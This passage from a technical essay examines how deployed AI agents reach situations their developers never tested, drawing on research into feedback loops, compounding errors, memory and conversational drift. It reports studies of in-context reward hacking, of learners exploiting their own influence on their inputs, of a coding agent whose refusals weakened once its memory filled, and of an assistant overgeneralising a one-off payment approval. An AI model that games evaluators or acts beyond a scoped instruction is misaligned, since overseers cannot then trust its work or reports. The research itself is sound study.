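The assistant follows the same policy in every column, so whether its inputs stay bounded depends on the strength of the feedback, *a*. If *a* is below 1, the average approaches 1/(1 − *a*) and never passes it. If *a* is 1 or more, the average grows until something outside the formula stops it, perhaps because the suppliers lose patience or the mail server fails. A short test measures *a* poorly, since the first and last columns differ by less than one message on day 2.

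The policy also affects this strength. If each reply draws 1.2 messages but the assistant answers only half its mail, the effective value of *a* is 0.6, and the average never exceeds 2.5.

A bounded average can make large inputs improbable without removing them from the policy set. Suppose *a* is 0.5 because each reply has an even chance of drawing one answer. The assistant could still receive ten messages on day 10 if every reply so far had drawn an answer. That would take 45 successes in a row, which has a probability of about one in 35 trillion. The largest possible number of messages grows by one every day, even though the average stays below 2.

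Retraining under squared loss can follow the same recursion. Perdomo and colleagues consider a model that forecasts a single number, where a forecast of θ always leads to an outcome of 1 + εθ. The best model for the latest data forecasts the latest outcome, so retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. Here β equals γ, so the condition for convergence is ε < 1. With ε = 1.2, retraining from a forecast of 0 gives 26 after ten rounds and 187 after twenty. A developer installs a new model at each of these rounds, while the assistant's inbox fills up under a single fixed policy.

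In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) shows how to control strong feedback when part of the outcome, which he calls the stable signal, does not depend on the model. In the recursion, this signal is the constant 1. His method penalizes large predictions, which divides each new forecast by 1 plus the size of the penalty. With feedback of 1.2 and a penalty of 0.5, the recursion becomes (1 + 1.2*x*)/1.5 and settles at about 3.3.

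However, the penalty changes which forecast is stable. Without it, the only stable forecast in this example is −5, and ordinary retraining from 0 moves further away from −5 each round. Hardt shows that when the feedback has the same strength for every input, the penalised model recovers the stable signal up to a scale factor. A video platform might then be able to rank videos by quality even if its predictions of watch time are too high or too low. He also shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate the strength of the feedback, provided that it stays constant. If the strength varies over time, the calculation needs further assumptions.

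### A world that responds gradually

The basic distribution map cannot describe the assistant's inbox. With fixed weights, it would give one distribution from the first day onwards, whereas the inbox depends on how many messages came the day before. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, add the missing dependence. In their version, the next distribution depends on both the current distribution and the deployed model:

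*d*ₜ = Tr(*d*ₜ₋₁; θₜ)

In one example of a transition map Tr, a fixed fraction of the population adapts in each round and the rest stays the same. If that fraction is 10%, about 35% of the original distribution remains after ten rounds under the same model, and about 4% after thirty. A developer who stopped collecting data after ten rounds would therefore have data that overrepresents the original distribution relative to later rounds.

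Even under a fixed model, such a world can alternate between two distributions forever. To rule this out, Brown and colleagues assume that the transition map is ε-jointly sensitive with ε below 1, which limits how much its output changes when the current distribution or the model changes. Repeated use of one model then leads to the same distribution from any starting point. This result is close to what a developer of a fixed-weight agent needs, and the inbox with *a* below 1 is a simple instance.

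Retraining is harder to control when outcomes depend on past outcomes as well as on the current forecast. The stability condition tightens to ε(1 + β/γ) < 1. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the next outcome is 1 + ε × (last outcome + current forecast). Retraining sets the forecast equal to the last outcome, so each new forecast is 1 + (2ε × the previous forecast). With ε = 0.6, a fixed model settles, and retraining would settle too if outcomes didn't depend on past outcomes. Because they do, retraining multiplies the gap between successive forecasts by 1.2 each time and never settles. A firm could therefore make its inputs grow without bound by retraining a system that would have been stable if left alone.

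These guarantees depend on how sensitive the transition map is, but Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify in practice that a fixed map exists, let alone how sensitive it is. They recommend reading their results as conditional on the world not reacting too strongly. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) also starts from an unknown transition map. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) assumes less about the world by letting each distribution depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. In return, it has a weaker goal, which is to find a sequence of models such that no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data the sequence produced.

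### Self-caused and outside drift

Inputs also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the deployed system. Suppliers merge, tax rules change, and December brings more invoices than August. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model both sources of change at once:

*D*ₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) · *D*(θ) + αₜ · *P*ₜ

*P*ₜ is a distribution that the model does not affect, and αₜ is its share of the data at time *t*. Data from *P*ₜ weaken the feedback. If they always make up at least half the data, a factor of 1.2 around the loop falls to at most 0.6, so retraining can tolerate twice the usual sensitivity.

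The outside share also drifts on its own. As *P*ₜ changes, so does the stable model, and retraining has to follow it. Lee and Zrnic measure the extra loss of the retrained models compared with the stable model of each moment. Their bound on the total extra loss grows with how far the stable model moves. The bound stays constant if the outside world is constant, but can become large if the outside world fluctuates rapidly.

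When a developer sees her agent's inputs changing, what she can do about it depends on the source of the change. Outside drift would occur under any policy, so she can study it in records from before the agent was deployed. Self-caused drift appears only in data from this policy or a similar one, but she can reduce it by changing the policy. In practice, the two are harder to separate than the formula suggests. For example, a cash shortage among suppliers is an outside event, but it could also make them follow up on every reply the assistant sends, which would raise *a*.

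### The incentive to change one's inputs

The optimal coin model did better by making its coins more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when learning systems discover this kind of strategy. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. For example, a news recommender that aims to predict clicks can improve by learning what its readers like, but also by changing their tastes or driving away readers who are hard to predict.

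Deploying a system can change its inputs in desirable ways. A collision warning, for example, changes its own data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose. The concern is that a system may improve its score in a way its designers did not intend. Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the system's score. They call the incentive revealed if the learner would learn the behaviour given ample capacity and training, and hidden if it still would not. A learner may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive because of insufficient training or chance.

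Two small tests were built to find out which training methods reveal the incentive. In the first, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. If the learner guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other does not vary on the next step and becomes easy to predict. The learner can therefore accept a larger error now to get a smaller one later.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

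| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating on the current step, but an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −0.5. The agent is trained to maximize only its current reward, so it should defect. If it often cooperates, it has learned to improve its own future inputs.

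Learners with ordinary training almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed, although their measure of success stayed the same. Learners that happen to have set up good conditions for themselves are more likely to be copied, even if no individual learner looks ahead.

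Krueger and colleagues found that cooperation can also persist without copying between learners. They tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, again with no weight on future rewards. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that mostly repeats its previous action usually cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. Cooperating can then look about as good as defecting. Giving future rewards no weight in training therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will ignore its influence on the future.

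As a remedy, the researchers moved the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training in both tests, though agents in some small populations still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy failed in a larger simulation of a news recommender. Population-based training improved accuracy sooner than ordinary training, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below.

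The researchers programmed the simulated readers to change, so these results are not evidence of how easily real readers change. They do show that a developer cannot tell from the score alone whether a system will exploit its influence. Removing the incentive would not stop the inputs from changing, since the assistant with the overflowing inbox receives extra mail even though it gains nothing from it.

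### Applying the theory to agents

Perdomo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, fits their framework if each data point is an entire run. *D*(θ) is then the distribution of histories that the policy produces, and a guarantee for an agent has to cover that distribution. However, treating a whole run as one data point does not show how the agent changes its inputs during the run. The bank in the lending example can inspect its new data before it deploys another model, but the office assistant may write to every supplier on Tuesday and act on their answers on Wednesday, before anyone has looked at them.

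The assumption of a smooth response is also doubtful for agents. When the deterministic assistant asked the manager about the first invoice instead of searching the drive, all 1,024 of its reachable histories changed. If two actions have almost equal scores, a tiny change in the weights can cause such a switch, so no finite ε satisfies the assumption. Sampling makes the probabilities change more smoothly, but small differences at each step can still build up over a long run.

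Even a valid bound on ε can miss the inputs that matter most for safety. Suppose a new model leads thieves to replace one message in 100,000 with an undetectable forgery, and the distance between a genuine message and a forged one is set to 1. The earth mover's distance between the old and new distributions is then only 0.00001, but the assistant would receive about a hundred forgeries in ten million messages.

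The stateful theory can treat each step of a run as a round, which brings it closer to an agent's circumstances. Its guarantee for a fixed model then requires the effects of past actions to fade, so that two worlds that differ today become more alike under the same policy. This is plausible after the assistant sends a clumsy email, which people soon forget, but not after it deletes the only copy of a contract, because the worlds with and without the contract stay as different as they were. Christiano wanted worst-case guarantees because of irreversible harm, but an action that causes such harm breaks the condition this guarantee depends on.

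## How a long run leads away from tested situations

An agent can end up in situations its developer didn't test even if nobody reacts to it. A single mistake is enough, because it becomes part of the history that determines the next action. Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns a task from records of an expert doing it, first worked out how much this can worsen performance.

Suppose the office assistant learned to enter payments in a spreadsheet by copying a bookkeeper, who works down a list of 100 invoices and puts each amount beside the right supplier. To test the assistant, the developer shows it the bookkeeper's half-finished lists, asks for the next entry in each and compares the answers with hers. The assistant gets one entry in a thousand wrong. But in use, it continues lists it has written itself. If it skips a row, every later amount lands beside the wrong supplier.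 The bookkeeper never skipped a row, so no list like this appears in her records or in the test.

### The T² bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total loss from such mistakes can grow with the square of the run's length. Let ε now be the learner's error rate in the expert's situations, meaning how often its action differs from the expert's, averaged over a run of *T* steps. The loss at each step is at most 1. The following argument is for a deterministic expert.

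1. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in a situation the expert could have been in.
2. The chance that its first mistake comes at step *t* is therefore at most its error rate on the expert's situations at that step.
3. These error rates add up to *T*ε over the run, so the chance of any mistake is at most *T*ε.
4. The test gives no information about what the learner does after a mistake. At worst, it gets every remaining step wrong, which costs at most *T*.

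Multiplying the chance of a mistake by its greatest possible cost gives

extra cost ≤ *T*ε × *T* = *T*²ε

With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the assistant would make 0.1 errors per list on average if each error affected only its own entry. If one error makes all later steps wrong, step *t* is wrong with probability 1 − 0.999^*t*. Adding these probabilities over 100 steps gives about 4.9 expected errors. The bound of 10 is about twice as high because it assumes that every mistake makes all 100 steps wrong, even a mistake near the end.

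| Steps in the run | Expected errors if each affects one step | Expected errors if the first makes all later steps wrong | *T*²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Doubling the list from 100 to 200 invoices almost quadruples the expected errors. This growth must eventually slow, since a run can't contain more errors than steps. At 1,000 steps, the bound no longer rules anything out.

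Hardly any list has close to the average of 4.9 errors. About 90.5% of the lists have no errors, and the rest have about 51 on average.

Errors can actually grow quadratically, so the growth is not just an artefact of a cautious proof. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. With the same ε and *T*, their formula for this example gives about 4.7 errors, slightly fewer than 4.9 because a second error can cancel the first.

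The third step of the proof matters most for reachability. It shows that the chance of a run ever leaving the expert's situations is at most 10%, and the actual figure in the worked case is 9.5%. So if the firm processes 1,000 lists, about 95 will include histories that no test on the bookkeeper's lists could have contained.

### Training on the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which collects training data in the situations the learner itself reaches:

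1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a policy on the record.
2. That policy performs the task, mistakes included.
3. The expert states what she would have done in each situation the policy reached.
4. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole collection and returns to step 2.

The bookkeeper would now see lists with skipped rows and show how to correct them. In early rounds she can also do some of the steps herself, so that a poor policy does not fill the data with situations a better one would never reach.

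If a policy has error rate ε in the situations its own actions lead to, its extra loss over *T* steps is at most *uT*ε. *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert acts from then on. If the bookkeeper would always notice a skipped row within five entries, *u* is 5 and the bound for 100 steps falls from 10 to 0.5. If nobody can repair the mistake, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is quadratic in *T* again. DAgger's guarantee also requires that some available policy does well on all the data DAgger collects, and the number of training rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to *uT*.

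In a racing game where a kart can fall off the track, ordinary imitation of a human driver did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance. A policy that imitated it often got stuck right against an obstacle, because the expert had never been there and so gave no example of jumping from that position. DAgger's policies eventually learned to get free because their training data included those positions.

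The gain was much smaller in a handwriting test, where DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. The program read words one letter at a time, using its previous guess to help identify the next letter. Most of its input was the image of that next letter, which its guesses could not change.

DAgger collects situations by sampling runs, so it mostly collects those the learner is likely to reach and can miss rare ones. It also requires running an unfinished policy where its mistakes do no harm. That works in a racing game, which puts the kart back on the track, but not for an agent handling real money, because the bank won't restore what the agent loses. The same problem limits what a developer can learn from trial deployments.

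### When errors do not compound

The worked case assumes that the assistant gets every step after its first mistake wrong. Suppose instead that it gets each of those steps wrong with probability *q*. In a run of 100 steps, an average of 4.79 steps come after the first mistake, so the expected number of errors is 0.095 + 4.79*q*.

| Error rate after the first mistake, *q* | Expected errors in 100 steps | Chance of at least one error |
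|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 9.5% |
| 10% | 0.57 | 9.5% |
| 50% | 2.49 | 9.5% |
| 100% | 4.89 | 9.5% |

Whether errors compound therefore depends on *q*, which a test on the expert's situations cannot measure. The last column does not change, because correcting a mistake reduces the harm from an untested situation but does not stop the agent from reaching it. A list with a skipped row and a correction is still one the bookkeeper never produced, even if the finished spreadsheet looks like hers.

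Recent studies suggest that *q* depends largely on whether something outside the agent reveals the error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) finds that agents writing software often miss their own mistakes but recover because the environment gives them detailed feedback. Agents doing general computer tasks tend to notice their errors but stay stuck without such feedback. In the survival game used in *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, often after a lot of trial and error, but they were worse at keeping track of details when no error message prompted them.

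Some of an agent's mistakes, such as skipping a row in a spreadsheet, produce no error message. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how an agent keeps using an early mistake, such as a wrong ID, as if it were correct, so its final output can be consistent but wrong. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) concludes that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes make it worse. It also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder for them to correct. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a benchmark on which agents were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognising external ones.

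An agent may also notice an error too late. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) points out that revising a decision in context does not undo what the agent has already done to the environment. The paper proposes returning the environment to an earlier state, which works only where somebody can restore that state.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, raise a different objection, which concerns the chance of making a mistake in the first place. They show that, for a deterministic expert, the learner's extra cost is at most on the order of

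*R* · log|Π| / *n*

Here *n* is the number of complete demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and *R* is the largest difference in total cost that a run can produce. The length of the run does not appear in the formula, provided that four conditions hold:

- The learner trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving a low probability to the action the expert took. Language models usually learn from text in this way.
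- The expert's own policy is among those the learner can choose.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step.
- *R* does not grow with the length of the run.

The proof considers whole runs instead of averaging over separate steps. Logarithmic losses add up over a run, so a learner with a low total loss assigns high probability to entire demonstrations. When the policy uses the same parameters at every step, a longer demonstration also provides more evidence about them. The *T*² bound still holds, but a learner that gets ten times as many steps per demonstration can have an ε about ten times smaller. Its chance of making a mistake somewhere in the run, *T*ε, then stays about the same.

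If the cost can reach 1 on every step, *R* equals *T*, and the bound grows in proportion to *T*, or to *T*² if the learner also needs separate parameters for each step. For experts whose actions vary at random, Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when every step can add to the cost, although a condition similar to recoverability can prevent it. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, normalised loss did not increase as runs got longer. Results for generating text were mostly similar but less clear.

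This is encouraging for a guarantee against catastrophes. If a developer counts one or more catastrophes in a run as a single failure, *R* = 1, so under the four conditions her bound does not worsen for longer runs. But the demonstrations must be as long as the runs in use and come from the same environment, so the result does not cover an assistant that learned from 20-step demonstrations and works for 2,000 steps. A developer also cannot easily confirm that a neural network can represent the bookkeeper's policy exactly.

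The *T*² bound is the right one for a finished agent if its developer knows its error rate, ε, only on situations that someone else reached. She can use *uT*ε if she has measured the error rate on the agent's own runs and knows that its mistakes can be repaired. The result without *T* helps her decide how many demonstrations to collect before training. Foster and colleagues accept that imitation is often unstable in practice and think current theory's assumptions are too coarse to explain why.

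### Loss of accuracy in language models

During a long run, a language model may become less accurate, its behaviour may drift, or it may reach a situation no tester has tried. These effects can occur separately, since a model can make more errors on a familiar problem or act correctly in a new situation. Only the third effect directly concerns which situations an agent can reach, but errors and drift can each lead to an untried situation.

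In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured models' accuracy on 600 instructions that they had split into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code and solving arithmetic problems. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. A simulated user first asked how long the boy would need to get ready, then revealed at most one further fact per turn.

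Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models performed on average 39% worse when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received the original at once. Models given all the pieces in a single message kept about 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction had not removed the necessary information. The drop came mostly from unreliability. A model's score in its better conversations fell by only 16%, while the gap between its better and worse conversations on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points.

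The models often guessed at missing facts, gave a full answer too early and kept relying on it even after the user supplied the facts. Repeating all the user's earlier messages at every turn helped only partly. On four of the tasks, it raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 65, compared with 93 when the model was given the full instruction at once. o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering, did no better than the other models.

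Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the explanation. They attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a loss of ability. The models did well when they received all the pieces in one message, which fits this view because it shows they could do the tasks. If they are right, handling users' intentions better could also reverse much of the drop.

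The problem persists in recent models, but training can reduce it. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that untrained baselines lost at least 31% in conversations of this type. A new training method recovered 75–100% of the gap, though it lowered the smallest model's accuracy on single messages. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports a related error in frontier models, which sometimes treat an instruction as still in force when it no longer applies.

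The researchers simulated these conversations and chose every fact the user would reveal. The results show that a model can do badly without reaching any unusual subject or task. The model's premature answers still make each history somewhat different, and the results do not separate the effect of errors in those answers from the effect of a longer context.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated these effects with a very simple task. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so one error did not automatically make later turns count as errors too.

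Accuracy fell as the runs continued. Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first test, made almost no errors on the first turn, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors after 15 turns. If accuracy stayed constant at 99.9% per step, a model would have a 50% chance of completing about 693 steps without an error, and at 99.99% it would have the same chance of completing about 6,931.

To find out why, the researchers replaced each model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, so length alone had little effect on them by that point. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it.

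Thinking models, which reason at length before they answer, did not show the effect. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 remained stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to succeed at the task rather than continue the pattern in their context, or because they didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Removing old turns from the context also helped models without thinking, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

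Self-conditioning means that *q* can exceed ε even when an error does not directly spoil later steps, though the results for thinking models show that this is not inevitable. Adding numbers is much simpler than office work, where an agent often needs its earlier results, so they can't simply be removed. Sinha and colleagues caution that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for reliable work on real tasks.

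### Drift in conversations between copies

Models can also drift when they have no assigned task. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes conversations between two copies of the model with minimal instructions, such as a statement that they had complete freedom. In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or nearly empty messages.

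Anthropic analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns each, and the word "consciousness" appeared in all of them, about 96 times each on average. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic called the end state a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations settle into from many starting points, and said that nobody had intentionally trained the model to behave this way. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, the researcher who set up the conversations recalls being startled that nearly all of them followed the same pattern.

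Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractors in newer models from several companies. Two copies of a model debated one of 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns, and the researchers converted each message into a list of numbers representing its content and style. Conversations began in a shared region and then separated by model. For every model, the distance to the nearest other model's endpoints was greater than the spread of its own endpoints. The pattern held when both copies had neutral roles and when the researchers reran some debates with different random seeds.

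An agent's endpoint also depends on its partner. When different models debated each other, each moved towards the other's usual endpoint, but some moved further than others. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A developer who has only studied conversations between copies of her own agent therefore cannot assume that it will reach the same endpoint when it talks to a supplier's agent.

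The end state can change between versions of a model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of unofficial notes on a later Anthropic experiment, reports that Claude Sonnet 4's most common topic was consciousness, at about 72% of conversations, while Opus 4.6's was whether the copies were merely performing, at about 46%. *Section 7* of the same notes reports that half of Claude Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty and that 55% ended in coherent loops of talk about the conversation itself. The spiritual theme still appears, though. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached it within the first half of their conversations and stayed there, as judged by a language model.

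### Arrival in untried situations

An attractor can make an agent's future easier to predict in one respect. If most conversations end on the same theme, a developer can group their histories and test how the agent acts once it reaches that theme. She first has to run the agent long enough to discover the theme. As with any grouping of histories, she also has to show that the agent treats them alike.

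The accuracy experiments offer less evidence about whether an agent's own actions lead it to untested situations, because Sinha and colleagues wrote the error-filled histories themselves and then tested the models on them. In the Super Mario experiment, the policy's own actions led it to positions that appeared nowhere in the expert's demonstrations. Claude Opus 4 did something similar when Anthropic had another model act as an auditor and give it specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful, to see how it would behave. These tests had nothing to do with spirituality, but Opus 4 entered the spiritual state within 50 turns in about 13% of the interactions. One interaction began with plans for a criminal network and ended in short lines of Buddhist-sounding verse.

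If 13% of such audits reach this state, a developer who ran only five would have had about an even chance of never seeing it. When Anthropic allowed the two freely conversing copies to end their conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, having discussed consciousness and thanked each other but not gone on to the emoji and silence. A developer who stopped every conversation at that point could also have missed what happened in longer ones, even after running thousands.

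## Tool outputs, memory and messages the agent has helped to write

When a run ends, the agent's context disappears, but the files it wrote and the messages it sent remain. Later runs and other agents can read them, so a mistake can lead to untested situations long after the run in which the agent made it.

### Five sources of input

What a tester needs to know to bound the office assistant's inputs depends on where they come from.

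| Source | Example | What a tester would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| The user | An instruction to pay this month's invoices | Which requests employees make, and who else can give instructions |
| The untouched world | A tax rate on a government website | Which pages the assistant can open, and how their contents vary |
| The agent's own earlier writing | A notes file about suppliers | Everything the assistant might have written in any earlier session |
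| People responding to the agent | A supplier's answer to a question | Which messages the assistant might send, and how people would answer each one |
| Other agents or copies | An entry that another copy made in a shared list | What those agents do, which storage they share, and whether they run on the same model |

A tester can collect user instructions and web pages before she deploys the assistant, although people may word their instructions differently once they know how it works. The assistant chooses which pages to open, but this doesn't change what they contain, so she could in principle check them all. The assistant's notes, the replies to its messages and the entries written by other copies of the assistant don't exist until agents have acted, so she can't collect them in advance.

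A single input can also have several sources. A supplier's reply often quotes the email it answers, so the assistant gets some of its own words back. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a paper on shared memory for groups of agents, points out that a stored record's content alone can't show which source it derives from, or whether someone has marked an earlier record it draws on as untrusted. A developer who wants to sort inputs by source therefore has to log the source each time the system stores something.

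### How a note becomes a fact

Suppose a supplier called Brandt changes banks.

1. On Monday, the finance manager tells the assistant to pay Brandt's March invoice into the new account and says she will check the account properly next week. The assistant pays and writes in its notes file, "Brandt: new account approved."
2. On Thursday, a new session starts with an empty context. The assistant opens the notes, takes the line as a fact and pays Brandt's April invoice into the same account. It records, "Brandt: paid to approved account, no problems."
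3. A month later, an employee asks for a short guide to paying suppliers. The assistant reads its payment records and writes, "Suppliers sometimes change banks. Paying into the new account has caused no problems."
4. Another supplier appears to announce a new account. A later session reads the guide and pays without asking the manager.

On Monday, the assistant mistakenly left out the words "for the March invoice". By Thursday, nothing in its context showed that they were missing.

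The manager can delete Monday's line, but the payment record and the guide will remain. This is an example of what Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call "error reproduction" in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. A stored rule influences what an agent does, the agent's actions are recorded in memory, and the agent later uses that record to derive a new rule with the same error. Deleting the first rule leaves the records and the later rules in place.

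Each time an agent writes a new rule, an earlier faulty rule may lead it to store another. Wang and colleagues split the probability of this into three factors. *q* is the probability that the agent's context includes records it made with a faulty rule, α is the probability that the new rule is then faulty too, and η is the probability that the system then stores it. The probability of all three is *q*αη. If the factors were 30%, 20% and 50%, it would be 3%. Reducing any factor to zero stops the process. A developer could do this by excluding all affected records, but would first have to identify them. Wang and colleagues do not claim that errors inevitably multiply, and the factors can change as the memory changes.

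In one set of experiments, agents with fixed weights wrote themselves guidance based on records of earlier tasks, then either stored or discarded it afterwards. Agents that discarded the guidance succeeded more often in all four comparisons. On text-based household tasks, agents using Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when they discarded the guidance and 26.7% when they stored it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the rates were much closer, at 96.0% and 92.7%. Discarded guidance can still affect later tasks, because the records of what the agent did under that guidance remain.

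Automatic checks offer limited help. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) describes a system in which the agent writes and revises its own memory documents, and other software checks that they have a consistent structure and refer to real evidence. These checks can't guarantee that the contents are correct or complete. Monday's note would pass them if it linked to the manager's message.

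### Reachability across sessions

Imagine that the ten invoices without bank details arrive on ten different days, and the assistant handles each one in a new session. A session with one turn has only six possible histories, so a tester who always starts with an empty notes file can quickly check them all. But the number of histories in the tenth session depends on what the file keeps from the first nine:

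| What the notes file keeps | Possible files at the start of session 10 | Possible histories in session 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 6 |
| Whether the latest reply contained the details | 2 | 12 |
| Whether each earlier reply contained the details | 512 | 3,072 |
| Every earlier action and reply | 10,077,696 | 60,466,176 |

With complete notes, there are exactly as many histories as in a single run of ten turns, so splitting the run into sessions does not help the tester. Real notes are free text and can vary far more. They can also preserve information longer than a context can, because a file keeps its contents until somebody changes them.

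Reachability therefore has to cover the whole series of sessions. Let *M*₀ contain only the storage at deployment, and let *M*ₖ contain every version of the storage that session *k* could leave behind after starting from some version in *M*ₖ₋₁. A history is reachable in session *k* if a possible instruction and some version of the storage in *M*ₖ₋₁ can produce it. A test that resets the memory before each session covers only *k* = 1. The developer could reset the memory in deployment too, but the assistant would lose everything useful it had learned, and the emails it had sent would still be in the suppliers' inboxes.

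An agent's behaviour can change greatly between its first session and later ones. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent with fixed weights. The agent worked through a standard set of software faults for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code, first without these summaries in its context and then with them. With the summaries, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

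This result covers only one agent, and the comparison doesn't show whether the content of the strategies caused the drop or whether any long text would have had the same effect. Either way, the 99.4% figure applies to an agent with an empty memory, and this agent's memory was no longer empty after it had done some work.

### Feedback that depends on the agent's own work

An agent also influences its inputs within a session when it revises its work in response to feedback. If the feedback is vague or wrong, the model may satisfy it at the expense of the real task, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking, and Pan and colleagues (2024) were among the first to study it. According to Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a system can come to exploit an evaluator's mistakes through revisions to a persistent prompt, as well as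 through training and selection among several outputs.

In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how false feedback affects programming. In each of 184 problems, they swapped the expected outputs of two tests so that no correct program could pass either one. A model wrote a program, saw the result of one test that the program failed, and revised the program over up to eight further turns. Separate hidden tests, all correct, measured whether the program worked.

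In this set-up, a model that writes a correct program on its first attempt can receive only false feedback, because the program fails only the two false tests. If the model then changes the program to pass a false test, the new version may fail some true tests, and the model can receive accurate feedback. The feedback available on each turn therefore depends on the program the model has just written.

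All six models tested became less accurate over the turns, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. For most of them, accuracy fell furthest at the first revision and did not recover, even though a model could fix every error by submitting a correct program on the next turn. GPT-5 tended to change its program to match a false test result, then reverse the change when it saw a true one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it steadily improved when all the tests were correct.

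The models rarely wrote special code just to produce the expected answer to a false test. More often, they decided that they had misunderstood the problem and solved a different one. This failure is harder to notice because the program may look like an honest attempt.

Training can worsen or reduce the problem, depending on the examples used. Qwen3 8B, a small model, produced 229 instances of such behaviour before Chen and colleagues trained it on multi-turn programming and 855 afterwards. When they added examples with false feedback to the training, the number fell to 85. The added examples also made the model slightly less accurate on a separate set of programming problems, perhaps because it had become too reluctant to accept feedback.

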